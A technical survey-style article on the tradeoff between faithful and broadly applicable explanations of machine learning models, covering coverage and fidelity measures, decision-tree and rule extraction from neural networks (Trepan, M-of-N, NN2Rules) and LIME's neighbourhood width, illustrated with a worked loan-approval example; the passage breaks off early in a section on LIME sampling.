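# The tradeoff between faithful and broadly applicable explanations of learned models

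## What faithful and broadly applicable mean

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to make the behaviour of complicated models understandable. It usually deals with learned models, such as neural networks, whose outputs depend on too many numerical parameters for anyone to read directly. An explanation replaces those parameters with something short, such as a rule, a small decision tree, a list of the features that counted most, or a few sentences of ordinary language. A short explanation has to leave something out, so it can match the model closely on a few inputs or loosely on many. This is the tradeoff between faithful and broadly applicable explanations. Researchers faced it in the 1990s when they extracted decision trees from neural networks, and they face it again now that language models describe their own reasoning.

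### A region and a rule

An explanation can be treated as a region, which is a set of inputs, paired with a simple rule that predicts the model's output on those inputs. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. A simple model explains a complex one on a region if its error there is close to the lowest that any candidate in its class achieves and its complexity stays under a fixed limit. The error condition is relative, so the best candidate meets it even if every candidate is a poor match. One therefore has to check the actual error too. The "two-level decision sets" of *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) include both the region and the rule explicitly, with an outer "if" that picks out a region and inner if-then rules that predict the model's output inside it.

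Three quantities then describe any explanation. Coverage is the share of inputs that fall in the region. Fidelity is the share of those inputs on which the rule gives the same output as the model. For a model $f$, a rule $g$, a region $R$ and inputs $x$ drawn from a distribution $D$:

$$\text{coverage} = P_{x \sim D}(x \in R) \qquad \text{fidelity} = P_{x \sim D}(g(x) = f(x) \mid x \in R)$$

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines coverage this way and uses "precision" for the fidelity of a single rule over the inputs it covers.

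The third quantity, size, has no single formula. Researchers measure it by the number of rules, the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero coefficients. These are all proxies for a quantity that *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes as the mental effort of understanding the explanation.

### A loan model

Suppose a lender's model approves anyone with an income of at least 40 thousand, except that applicants under 25 need at least 60 thousand. Incomes are uniformly distributed from 0 to 100 thousand, 20% of applicants are under 25, and age is independent of income.

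The rule "income at least 40, so approved" covers 60% of applicants. It is wrong for people under 25 who earn between 40 and 60, who make up 4% of all applicants (20% of the 20% in that income range). The rule is right for 56 out of every 60 people it covers, a precision of 93.3%. Raising the threshold to 60 removes the errors but reduces coverage to 40%. Keeping the threshold at 40 and adding "aged 25 or over" also removes the errors and covers 48%, but the rule then has two conditions instead of one.

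| Explanation | Conditions | Coverage | Fidelity where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least 40, so approved | 1 | 60% | 93.3% |
| Income at least 60, so approved | 1 | 40% | 100% |
| Income at least 40 and aged 25 or over, so approved | 2 | 48% | 100% |
| Approved if income is at least 40, otherwise denied | 1 | 100% | 96% |
| Approved if income is at least 60, or at least 40 and aged 25 or over; otherwise denied | 3 | 100% | 100% |

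The fourth row is a little awkward for the idea of a tradeoff, because it has both more coverage and higher fidelity than the first row. The people it adds, those with incomes below 40, are easy for a rule to get right because the model turns all of them down. Widening a region lowers fidelity only when a rule of that length gets the new inputs wrong more often than the old ones.

The 96% is also an average across all applicants. Every error is on an applicant under 25, and for that group the rule is right only 80% of the time. Subhash and colleagues treat homogeneity, meaning that an explanation is equally good for different groups of inputs, as a separate property.

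The last row is the model itself, so it has full coverage and perfect fidelity. The same is true of a complete copy of any model, however large, because it always makes the same predictions as the original. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses this to object to the whole practice, arguing that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need both. The full loan model can serve as its own explanation because anyone can keep three conditions in mind, but a copy of a large neural network is too big for anyone to use that way. The tradeoff therefore arises only when the size of the explanation is limited. A reader who will accept just one condition has to choose among the first, second and fourth rows, while a reader who will accept three can use the full model.

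A very narrow rule can be true but useless. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, point out that perfect precision is trivial to get by adding conditions until only the input being explained satisfies them. Using many narrow rules doesn't get around the limit on an explanation's size. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) notes that rules with more conditions each cover fewer inputs, so reaching high coverage takes more rules.

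All of these percentages depend on who applies. If the lender starts advertising at universities and half of its applicants are under 25, the first rule still covers 60% of all applicants, but its precision drops to 83.3%, even though neither the model nor the rule has changed.

### Local and global surrogates

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one. A global surrogate imitates the complex model over all the inputs on which people use it. Trepan, an early method from the 1990s, builds a global surrogate by growing a decision tree to match a neural network. A local surrogate imitates the complex model only near one chosen input. LIME, the best-known method for building local surrogates, usually fits a small linear model near that input.

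*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure that most local methods share. These methods sample inputs near the input being explained, run the model on them, optionally give more weight to the closest samples, and fit a simple model to these inputs and outputs. They differ mostly in how they define "near".

Poyiadzi and colleagues treat local and global as two ends of a scale, set by the radius of the neighbourhood an explanation covers. A smaller radius allows a more faithful explanation of the same size, or a smaller one that is equally faithful. In one experiment they trained a neural network on a toy dataset with two features and picked one input. They then fitted a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) to 2,000 points sampled from circles of different sizes around it. As expected, fidelity rose as the circles shrank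 and then levelled off, but the coefficient on the first feature was positive in the widest circle and negative in the narrower ones. Someone who read the wide explanation would conclude that raising this feature pushes the model towards one class, and a narrow explanation would lead them to the opposite conclusion. This toy example gives little evidence of how often such reversals happen, but it does show that readers need to know the radius to interpret a local explanation.

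### Matching outputs and giving the real reasons

Fidelity compares only the outputs of the explanation and the model. Faithfulness is more demanding. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Subhash and colleagues found no settled usage in the literature, and many papers treat the two words as synonyms. The distinction matters because an explanation can have excellent fidelity and still give the wrong reasons.

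Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history, but not race, to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that mentions only race could match the model's predictions fairly well while being false about what the model computes. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can match a model on every input that occurs and still name the wrong feature. In their construction, two features always have equal values. The model outputs 1 when the second feature is zero or more, and the explanation gives the same rule for the first feature, so fidelity is 100%. The loan model would have this problem if every applicant under 25 were a student and nobody else was. "Income at least 40 and not a student" would then have the same coverage and precision as the age rule.

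Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested how such explanations affect people's trust in a model. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, and wrote three explanations of it with fidelity between 97% and 99%. They then showed 41 law students either the model or one of the explanations and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. Of those who saw the model itself, 9.1% said yes, compared with 88% of those who saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned previous jail terms and missed court dates instead. Each of the four groups had only about ten people, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the fidelity scores did not predict it.

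Rudin also writes that explanations cannot have perfect fidelity. I think this is compatible with the theorem, because Rudin is considering all possible inputs and the theorem concerns only those that appear in the data. An input outside the data, such as a 24-year-old who isn't a student, would show that the student rule differs from the model.

 Agreement over a wide range of inputs, including unusual ones, is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than agreement on ordinary data.

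Disagreement is easier to interpret, because an explanation that predicts different outputs from the model's can't be a full account of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg list this among the standard tests for unfaithfulness, but they warn against treating such tests as pass or fail. An explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it fails. They would rather researchers measure degrees of faithfulness, for instance by identifying the parts of the input space where an explanation is faithful.

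Fidelity can be a weak sign that an explanation is correct, even for a single prediction. *On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (2021) reports a test of LIME on audio clips in which the experimenters knew which segment determined the model's output. Explanations that picked the right segment had only slightly higher fidelity on average than those that picked a wrong one, and the two ranges overlapped heavily.

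Measuring faithfulness directly would be better, but there is no agreed way to do it. One common measure keeps only the features listed in an explanation and checks whether the model's output stays the same. Another deletes those features and checks how far the model's score falls. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

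### Self-explanations

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in ordinary language, of why it gave an output or how it decides. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes chain-of-thought explanations, where the model writes out its reasoning step by step, from post-hoc ones, where it justifies an answer it has already given.

Self-explanations rarely state the region of inputs they cover, but they often imply one. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) gives an example from image classification: if "contains a zebra" is the reason for labelling one picture "savannah", then any picture with a zebra should get that label. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. It treats a self-explanation much like a local surrogate and tests whether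 the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. A self-explanation can also be global. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but an accurate report of it would let an auditor predict every refusal.

Whether real self-explanations help in this way seems to depend on the task. Mayne and colleagues found that they did for yes-or-no questions about tabular data, such as patient records. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looked at odd behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts and found no benefit from explanations given by models without special training.

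### Why breadth matters

People use explanations to predict what a model will do on inputs they haven't seen. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues treat this kind of prediction as central to interpretability. Subhash and colleagues observe that users often assume an explanation for one input also applies to similar-looking inputs.

Shanklin and colleagues describe how US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Suppose the loan model rejects a 22-year-old who earns 50, and the letter gives the reason as "income below 60". This is accurate for the applicant, since an income of 60 would have been enough. But a 30-year-old friend who also earns 50 reads the letter and decides not to apply, although the model would have approved the loan. As a general rule, "income below 60, so denied" covers 60% of applicants and is right for 73.3% of them. Adding "under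 25" makes the rule right every time but cuts its coverage to 12%.

How broad an explanation needs to be depends on what it is used for. Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest that local explanations suit a decision-maker who plans to review every output, while global ones suit someone who has to validate a model before it makes decisions without human involvement. The rejected applicant can manage with the 12% rule. An auditor who has to approve or block the whole system needs an explanation that covers everybody, and has to accept either some errors or a longer explanation.

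## Trees and rules extracted from whole networks

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) introduced Trepan, a method that grows a single decision tree to match a whole network. The tree puts each input through a series of yes-or-no tests until it reaches a leaf that names a class. Every input reaches a leaf, so coverage is always 100%, and a smaller tree can reduce only fidelity.

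### How Trepan grows a tree

Ordinary decision-tree algorithms, such as C4.5, learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. Trepan starts with the network's training examples but replaces their labels with the network's outputs, since the goal is to match the network even when the network is wrong. It can also generate new inputs and run the network on them.

The new inputs matter most near the bottom of the tree. Each split divides the examples, so an ordinary algorithm often has to choose its lowest splits using only a few of them. Trepan considers a minimum number of inputs before every split (1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments) and generates more when too few training examples reach the node. Each generated input must satisfy all the tests on the path to that node. Within that constraint, Trepan draws each feature's value at random from the values that feature takes in the training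 data.

Drawing the features separately produces some combinations that never occur in the data, which can help. In the version of the loan example where the under-25s are exactly the students, Trepan would generate some young applicants who aren't students, and so could distinguish the age rule from the student rule. But the tree may also use some of its limited size on applicants who don't exist.

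Each split in a Trepan tree can have the form "at least m of these n conditions". For example, "at least 2 of (a, not b, c)" is true when any two of the three hold. Expressing that with rules that only join conditions by "and" takes three rules, and "at least 5 of 10" would take 252. To find a split, Trepan first picks the single condition that best separates the classes. It then tries adding conditions one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. This search is greedy, so it may miss the best split.

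Trepan also has to decide which node to work on next. It scores each node $n$ by

$$f(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the node. The score is therefore the share of all inputs that the tree currently gets wrong there, which is also the most that further splitting at that node could add to the tree's overall fidelity. Suppose the tree for the loan model has only one test so far, "income at least 40". The 40% of applicants who fail it are all denied by the model, so their node scores zero. The other 60% go to a node with a fidelity of 93.3%, which scores 0.04, and Trepan would split that one next.

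Trepan makes a node a leaf once it is very likely that the network gives nearly all inputs reaching that node the same output. The tree also stops growing when it reaches a size limit, which Craven and Shavlik set at 15 internal nodes (nodes that hold tests). They included the limit because describing some networks with high fidelity may take a very large tree.

### How well the trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on networks with a single hidden layer of at most 40 units. The tasks were diagnosing heart disease, recognizing promoters (stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene), recognizing DNA that codes for proteins, and classifying congressional voting records. All percentages below come from examples that neither the network nor the tree saw in training.

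| Dataset | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity | Trepan internal nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees have few nodes, but node counts understate their complexity because one node can hold many conditions. Its protein-coding tree has 36 conditions in total, far fewer than the 155 in the C4.5 tree. For promoters, however, Trepan's trees average 23.8 conditions and C4.5's average 11.2.

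Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, objects that this kind of extraction learns the same thing twice, since one could fit the tree to the original data rather than to a network that makes mistakes. Craven and Shavlik's results partly answer this objection, because Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four datasets. They were also more accurate than those of ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n splits but learns directly from the data, so the form of the splits doesn't account for the difference. On the promoters dataset, though, Trepan's lead over both algorithms was not statistically significant.

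The promoter tree agrees with the correct answers more often than with the network. There are only two classes, so when the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. We can therefore calculate from the averages how often the tree matches the network's mistakes. It agrees with the network on about 90% of the inputs the network gets right, but on only about 40% of those it gets wrong. The same calculation for protein coding gives about 95% and 58%. Someone using these trees to predict the network's mistakes would do much worse than the overall fidelity suggests.

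Trepan needs only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to neural networks of any design and to other kinds of models. Craven's thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), extends it to groups of networks, a network that forecasts exchange rates and one that controls elevators. Researchers still use the general approach, and *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) applies it to BERT-based language models in a case study of gender bias.

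### Reading the weights instead

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) proposed a taxonomy that researchers still use. Its best-known criterion is how much a method uses the network's internals. "Decompositional" methods derive rules from the weights for each hidden and output unit, then combine them. "Pedagogical" methods, such as Trepan, only query the network, and "eclectic" methods mix the two approaches. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023), a review of 89 papers, lists the other four criteria as the form of the rules, their quality, the computation required, and how much the method requires of the network's design and training.

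The M-of-N method of Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, is a good example of reading the weights. It treats each unit as a switch that turns on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than a threshold. Earlier algorithms searched for every combination of inputs that would exceed the threshold, but the number of combinations can double with each additional input. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the resulting rules were variations on a single "m of n" rule, and they designed a method to find that rule directly:

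1. Group the incoming links of each unit that have similar weights.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Delete the groups that make no significant difference to whether the unit turns on.
4. Retrain the thresholds, since the earlier steps may have changed when units turn on.
5. Write one rule for each unit from the remaining weights and its threshold.
6. Simplify the rules, removing the weights where possible.

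In their example, a unit has three incoming links with a weight of 6.1 and four with a weight of 1.1. Two strong links add up to 12.2, which is enough to turn the unit on, but one strong link and all four weak ones add up to only 10.5, which is too little. The weak links can never change the result, so the method deletes them and the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

Towell and Shavlik compared M-of-N with their own version of the earlier search on two DNA tasks. For promoters, the search produced 322 rules, which agreed with the network on 87% of the training examples. M-of-N produced fewer than 14 rules, which agreed on 99%. The other task was to find the boundaries where cells splice out superfluous DNA, and there the search agreed with the network on 86% of examples and M-of-N on 93%. The shorter explanation was also more faithful because its form suited what the networks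 had learned, and limiting an explanation's size reduces faithfulness less when the form is suitable.

Although the M-of-N rules were extracted by reading the network's weights, they still agreed with the network on only 10% of its errors for promoters and 31% for splicing. These figures come from training examples, on which a network usually makes few mistakes, so they may rest on a small number of cases.

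M-of-N also requires much stronger assumptions about the network than Trepan does. Towell and Shavlik built their networks from existing biological rules, so each unit had a meaning from the start. They assumed that training would leave those meanings mostly unchanged and that every unit would be almost fully on or almost fully off.

Al Iqbal's own method, HERETIC, is eclectic. It trains a small decision tree to imitate each unit, then substitutes the trees into one another until only the original inputs remain. Al Iqbal concedes that the result would be as hard to understand as the network, so HERETIC finally runs a program that simplifies logical formulas.

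Methods that read the weights of deeper networks can produce explanations that are long and inexact. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports one test in which a version of DeepRED, an earlier method of this kind, extracted more than 9,000 rules on average but matched the network only 88% of the time.

### Rule lists that match the network exactly

Some methods match the network exactly, however long the explanation becomes. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) converts a small network into a list of rules that gives the same output as the network on every possible input. The method relies on ReLU units, which most modern networks use. A ReLU unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed set of units that are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted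 sum. NN2Rules goes through the network layer by layer and finds the combinations of feature values that turn each unit on or off.

Lal and Mithal illustrate rule extraction with a toy network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour and size. Each of its two hidden units outputs 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. The output unit predicts "ripe" only if their sum is at least 1. The network is therefore equivalent to two rules, "if red and medium, then ripe" and "if red and big, then ripe", with "not ripe" for everything else.

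They then applied the method to four public datasets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. They first sorted any numerical features into three ranges, so that all the features were categories. Because the full rule lists were long, they also tried keeping only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Rules in full list | Rules kept | Fidelity of kept rules | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
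|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full lists have 100% fidelity by construction, but the list for a network with nine hidden units has 12,802 rules, too many for anyone to keep in mind. The training data for Adult Income contain only 1,793 distinct cases in the positive class, so a list of those cases would be about a seventh as long, although it wouldn't match the network on other inputs. Shorter exact lists may well exist, because NN2Rules always processes the features in the same order, and Lal and Mithal note that this breaks broad rules into several narrow ones.

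The fidelity lost by shortening a rule list varies a lot between datasets. For Adult Income, dropping 96% of the rules lowered fidelity by less than one percentage point. For Cars, dropping 19 of the 182 rules lowered it by 5.5 points, which left the list slightly less faithful than a tree from a simplified Trepan (95.1%). That version of Trepan generated no new inputs, so the comparison probably understates what the original can do.

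The last column is more worrying for anyone who wants to use the rules to find a model's mistakes, because on Nursery and Cars the shortened lists matched the network on only about half of its errors. Those two percentages are rough, since they are consistent with just 32 errors for Nursery and 13 for Cars, but they fit with the results for Trepan and M-of-N. Lal and Mithal suggest that a network's errors often come from false patterns, or from patterns that are rare in the training data, and that an explanation that depends on the same data is likely to miss them. In their experiment, they deleted the rules that no training example had used.

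Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020), in *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, match networks exactly with far fewer rules by allowing more complicated conditions. Each test in their trees can compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, whereas an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. They converted small ReLU networks for 20 problems, all with 100% fidelity, and the average number of rules per problem ranged from about 10 to 282. In one task, steering a simulated sheepdog to collect sheep, the networks had four inputs and two hidden layers of five units. The exact trees had 232 rules on average, while ordinary trees fitted to the networks' outputs had 791 and matched the networks only 94% of the time.

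The number of rules is a poor measure of size here, though, because the method of Nguyen and colleagues in a sense moves the complexity from the list of rules into the individual conditions. A typical rule in the exact trees has between 9 and 11 conditions, and each condition can be a weighted sum that means little to a reader. On HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, the exact trees had about 110 rules with 11 such conditions each. The ordinary trees had 86 rules with about seven simple conditions each, and a fidelity of 85%.

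All of these exact conversions used very small networks, with modest datasets or few possible inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues likewise found that most extraction methods suit only shallow networks. Larger networks are difficult because each ReLU unit can be on or off, and each combination of on and off units may need its own rule. Ten units have 1,024 combinations and 100 units have more than $10^{30}$, although many combinations never occur in practice. Even checking a finished set of rules can be hard. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether any ReLU network could obey a given set of logical rules, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Researchers have been able to do more with exact explanations of single predictions, and some have trained networks so that small trees will fit them.

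### Faithful to the network or accurate about the world

Craven and Shavlik wanted trees that were both faithful to the network and accurate about the data. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, argues that researchers had confused these two separate goals. Zhou reasons that when the network gets an input wrong, the extracted rules can either copy the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Rules with perfect fidelity must have the same accuracy as the network.

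Fidelity and accuracy conflict only where the network is wrong, since copying a correct output improves both. The rules' accuracy also can't differ from the network's by more than the share of cases on which the two disagree, so rules with 95% fidelity can be at most five percentage points more or less accurate than the network.

Zhou recommends choosing a goal first. Someone who wants an accurate system that people can understand is doing rule extraction *using* neural networks, and should ignore fidelity because the network is just a tool for finding good rules. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand how a particular network behaves, and should ignore accuracy. Rules that are more accurate than the network are then a bad sign, because they can't be a true account of how it works.

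Suppose applicants under 25 who earn between 40 and 60 thousand would repay their loans, so the lender's model is wrong to reject them. The rule "approved if income is at least 40, otherwise denied" then predicts repayment better than the model does. A lender looking for a simple replacement should be happy to use it. But it would mislead an auditor investigating age discrimination, because it leaves out how the model treats young applicants. On this view, Al Iqbal's objection to learning from a flawed network applies only to the lender, since the auditor wants to know about the flaws.

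Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how far the two goals can come apart for models that predict numbers. Agreement is then a matter of degree, and Eshbaugh measures it with a "linearity score", which compares a network $f$ with the linear model $g$ that best imitates it:

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\text{Var}(f(x))}$$

This is the statistic $R^2$, with the network's outputs in place of the true values. A score of 1 means the linear model reproduces the network perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

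One of the experiments used data on medical insurance costs. The linear surrogate had a $\lambda$ of 0.92, which suggests that it explained the network well, but it predicted the true costs less accurately than the network did, with an $R^2$ of 0.67 compared with 0.87. A linear model fitted directly to the data reached 0.78.

The surrogate predictably did worse than the network. The network's advantage over the ordinary linear model was only 0.09, and a linear surrogate can't represent the non-linear patterns behind it. The 8% of the network's variation that the surrogate missed can therefore include most of that advantage. The surrogate also did clearly worse than the ordinary linear model, which is more surprising and suggests that it picked up some of the network's errors by imitating it. This result comes from one small network on one dataset, so it shows that the gap can be large but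 not how common such gaps are.

The surrogate predicts the network well, so its low accuracy on the true costs is not a flaw for Zhou's second goal. But it would be a mistake to treat the surrogate as an account of what drives insurance costs, or of why the network beats simpler models.

Surrogates for much larger models leave similar gaps. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) examines how DeBERTa, a transformer language model, scores student writing. The researchers fitted several kinds of surrogate to predict DeBERTa's scores from observable features of the writing. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in those scores. The researchers therefore treat their findings about which features matter as describing only that portion of the scoring. A random forest is also too large to read, so the surrogate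 itself needed explaining.

Eshbaugh's other main experiment shows how a single overall score can hide differences between groups of inputs. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it and its linear surrogate on the top and bottom tenths as well. In the middle range, $\lambda$ was about 0.65, and the surrogate predicted the true prices clearly less well than the network did. In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted prices better than the network because the network had become much less accurate, but $\lambda$ was almost the same and so did not reflect this change. In the bottom tenth, $\lambda$ fell to 0.29, so the surrogate, which roughly approximated the network elsewhere, was of little use for predicting its outputs on the lowest-income homes.

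## Linear models fitted around one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) only has to match the model near one input, whereas Trepan's trees have to cover every input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME for models too complicated for any readable explanation to match everywhere. In LIME's linear models, each coefficient shows how strongly a feature raises or lowers the output.

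Ribeiro and colleagues write that global fidelity would imply local fidelity. This is true only if fidelity is high everywhere. An explanation with high average fidelity can still match the model poorly for some inputs, as it did for the under-25s in the loan example, so a 22-year-old has good reason to want a local explanation.

### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME first describes the input in terms that people can read, whatever features the model uses internally. For a text, these are the words it contains. For an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. LIME then looks for the explanation $g$ that minimizes the sum of two terms:

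$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the model, and $G$ is the set of candidate explanations. The term $\Omega$ penalizes size, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error near $x$. For linear explanations, the error is a weighted sum of squares over a set of samples $z$, where $z'$ is the readable description of $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

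The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the sample and the input grows, and the width $\sigma$ controls how quickly. For text and images, the size penalty is zero up to a limit of $K$ features and infinite beyond it. The user therefore fixes the size in advance, and LIME only has to minimize the error. It does this in five steps:

1. Generate samples by deleting random words from the text or greying out random superpixels. For tabular data, the standard software draws each feature from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the training data.
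2. Run the model on every sample.
3. Weight the samples by their closeness to the input.
4. Choose $K$ features with the lasso, a kind of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
5. Fit the coefficients of those features by least squares.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the right features by training classifiers on reviews of books and DVDs. They used only models simple enough that they could see which words each prediction relied on, at most 10 for any review. LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. This is better evidence of faithfulness than a fidelity score, but it comes from models that were already largely understandable without LIME.

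"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes another experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. 27 students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of its predictions. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 students mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using, and 10 trusted the classifier. Afterwards, 25 mentioned snow and only 3 trusted it. The students had drawn a general conclusion from a few local explanations. They were right, because the classifier treated snow the same way in 60 other photos, but a local explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will behave the same way on other inputs.

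### The width sets the region

The objective has terms for error and size but none for coverage, which is affected only by the width $\sigma$. A sample at distance $\sigma$ from the input has a weight of 0.37, and one at twice that distance has a weight of 0.02. Because the weights decrease gradually with no boundary, LIME's region isn't strictly a set of inputs, and calculating its coverage requires choosing a cut-off.

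For tabular data, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, after the software has rescaled them to have equal spread. Consider an input at the centre of the data. If there are $d$ features, the squared distance to a typical sample is about $d$, so the formula above gives that sample a weight of about

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d}{0.75^2\, d}\right) = e^{-1.78} \approx 0.17$$

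A typical sample from anywhere in the data therefore gets about a sixth of the maximum weight, which makes the default neighbourhood quite broad. In his textbook chapter *LIME*, Molnar asks where the 0.75 comes from and calls choosing the neighbourhood an unsolved problem for tabular data. His best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense.

Kopper's *LIME and Neighborhood* gives an example of how much the fitted slope can depend on this setting. A random forest has learned a wavy relationship between a feature and the output. For one input on a downward stretch, a width of 0.08 gives a slope of −4.5, which fits the forest's behaviour there, while a width of 2 gives a slope of +0.64.

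In a second example, the output rises by 5 for each unit of a feature up to a certain point, then stays flat. Widths between about 0.1 and 0.7 recovered the correct local slope. Larger widths gave roughly the average slope over the whole range, and smaller ones gave slopes that varied widely from run to run. Kopper suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients. Almost any width works for a linear model, but the range of good widths shrank as the relationship became more complicated.

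The same thing happens with text. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that coefficients can change sign with the width. Researchers have proposed various ways of choosing the width, but *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) still found no widely accepted criterion for real problems, where nobody knows the correct local behaviour in advance.

### Changing the radius on purpose

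Poyiadzi and colleagues defined the region explicitly by sampling uniformly, without weights, from a sphere around the input, so the radius alone determined what the surrogate had to match. In their first experiment, on the "half-moons" dataset of two interlocking crescents of points, they found that a coefficient can change sign as the region widens. The boundary between the crescents bends, so the line that best fits a short stretch of it can slope the opposite way from the line that best fits the whole.

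To see how much the result depended on the sample, they then fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each to a fresh draw of only 200 points. As the radius grew, average fidelity again tended to fall, the surrogates differed slightly more from one another, and the coefficient moved gradually from negative to positive. Where the coefficient is close to zero, its sign may depend on which points were drawn. Someone who saw only an explanation from that radius might decide that the feature doesn't matter, when its effect is negative near the input and positive further out.

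Poyiadzi and colleagues next used decision trees on "circles", a toy dataset in which one class surrounds the other. Trees with no size limit had good fidelity at every radius, and they became smaller as the region shrank. The researchers also capped the trees at depths of 4 and 1. A tree of depth 1 splits the data once, on a single feature, so its boundary is one straight line parallel to an axis. That line can't separate a ring from what it encloses, but it can roughly follow a short piece of the ring's edge.

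The third dataset contains real medical data on diabetes, with the outcome split at its median to make two classes. They used logistic regression with a lasso penalty at several radii, gradually relaxing the penalty at each radius so that more features could enter. As the radius shrank, accuracy generally rose for a given penalty, and the models at the start of the sequence needed fewer features.

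All three experiments show the same trend, but two of them use toy data with two features and explain a single input. Exceptions are easy to construct. In the loan example, the best rule that uses only an income threshold matches the model for 96% of all applicants. Among applicants who earn between 40 and 60 thousand, the best such rule is to approve everyone, which matches the model for only 80% of them. The match is worse in this narrower range because it contains exactly the people whose outcome depends on age.

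A radius is also a poor guide to coverage when there are many features. If inputs are spread evenly over a square, the largest circle that fits inside covers 79% of them. With ten features, the largest sphere in the corresponding cube covers only 0.25%. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that a sphere is a generic choice and suggest stretching it along some features to suit the user. They also recommend looking at explanations for a range of radii. This would at least reveal a reversal, but the user would have to read several explanations.

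### When a local explanation isn't local

Simply reducing the width in response to these results often fails, because LIME draws its samples without regard to the width and uses it only afterwards to weight them.

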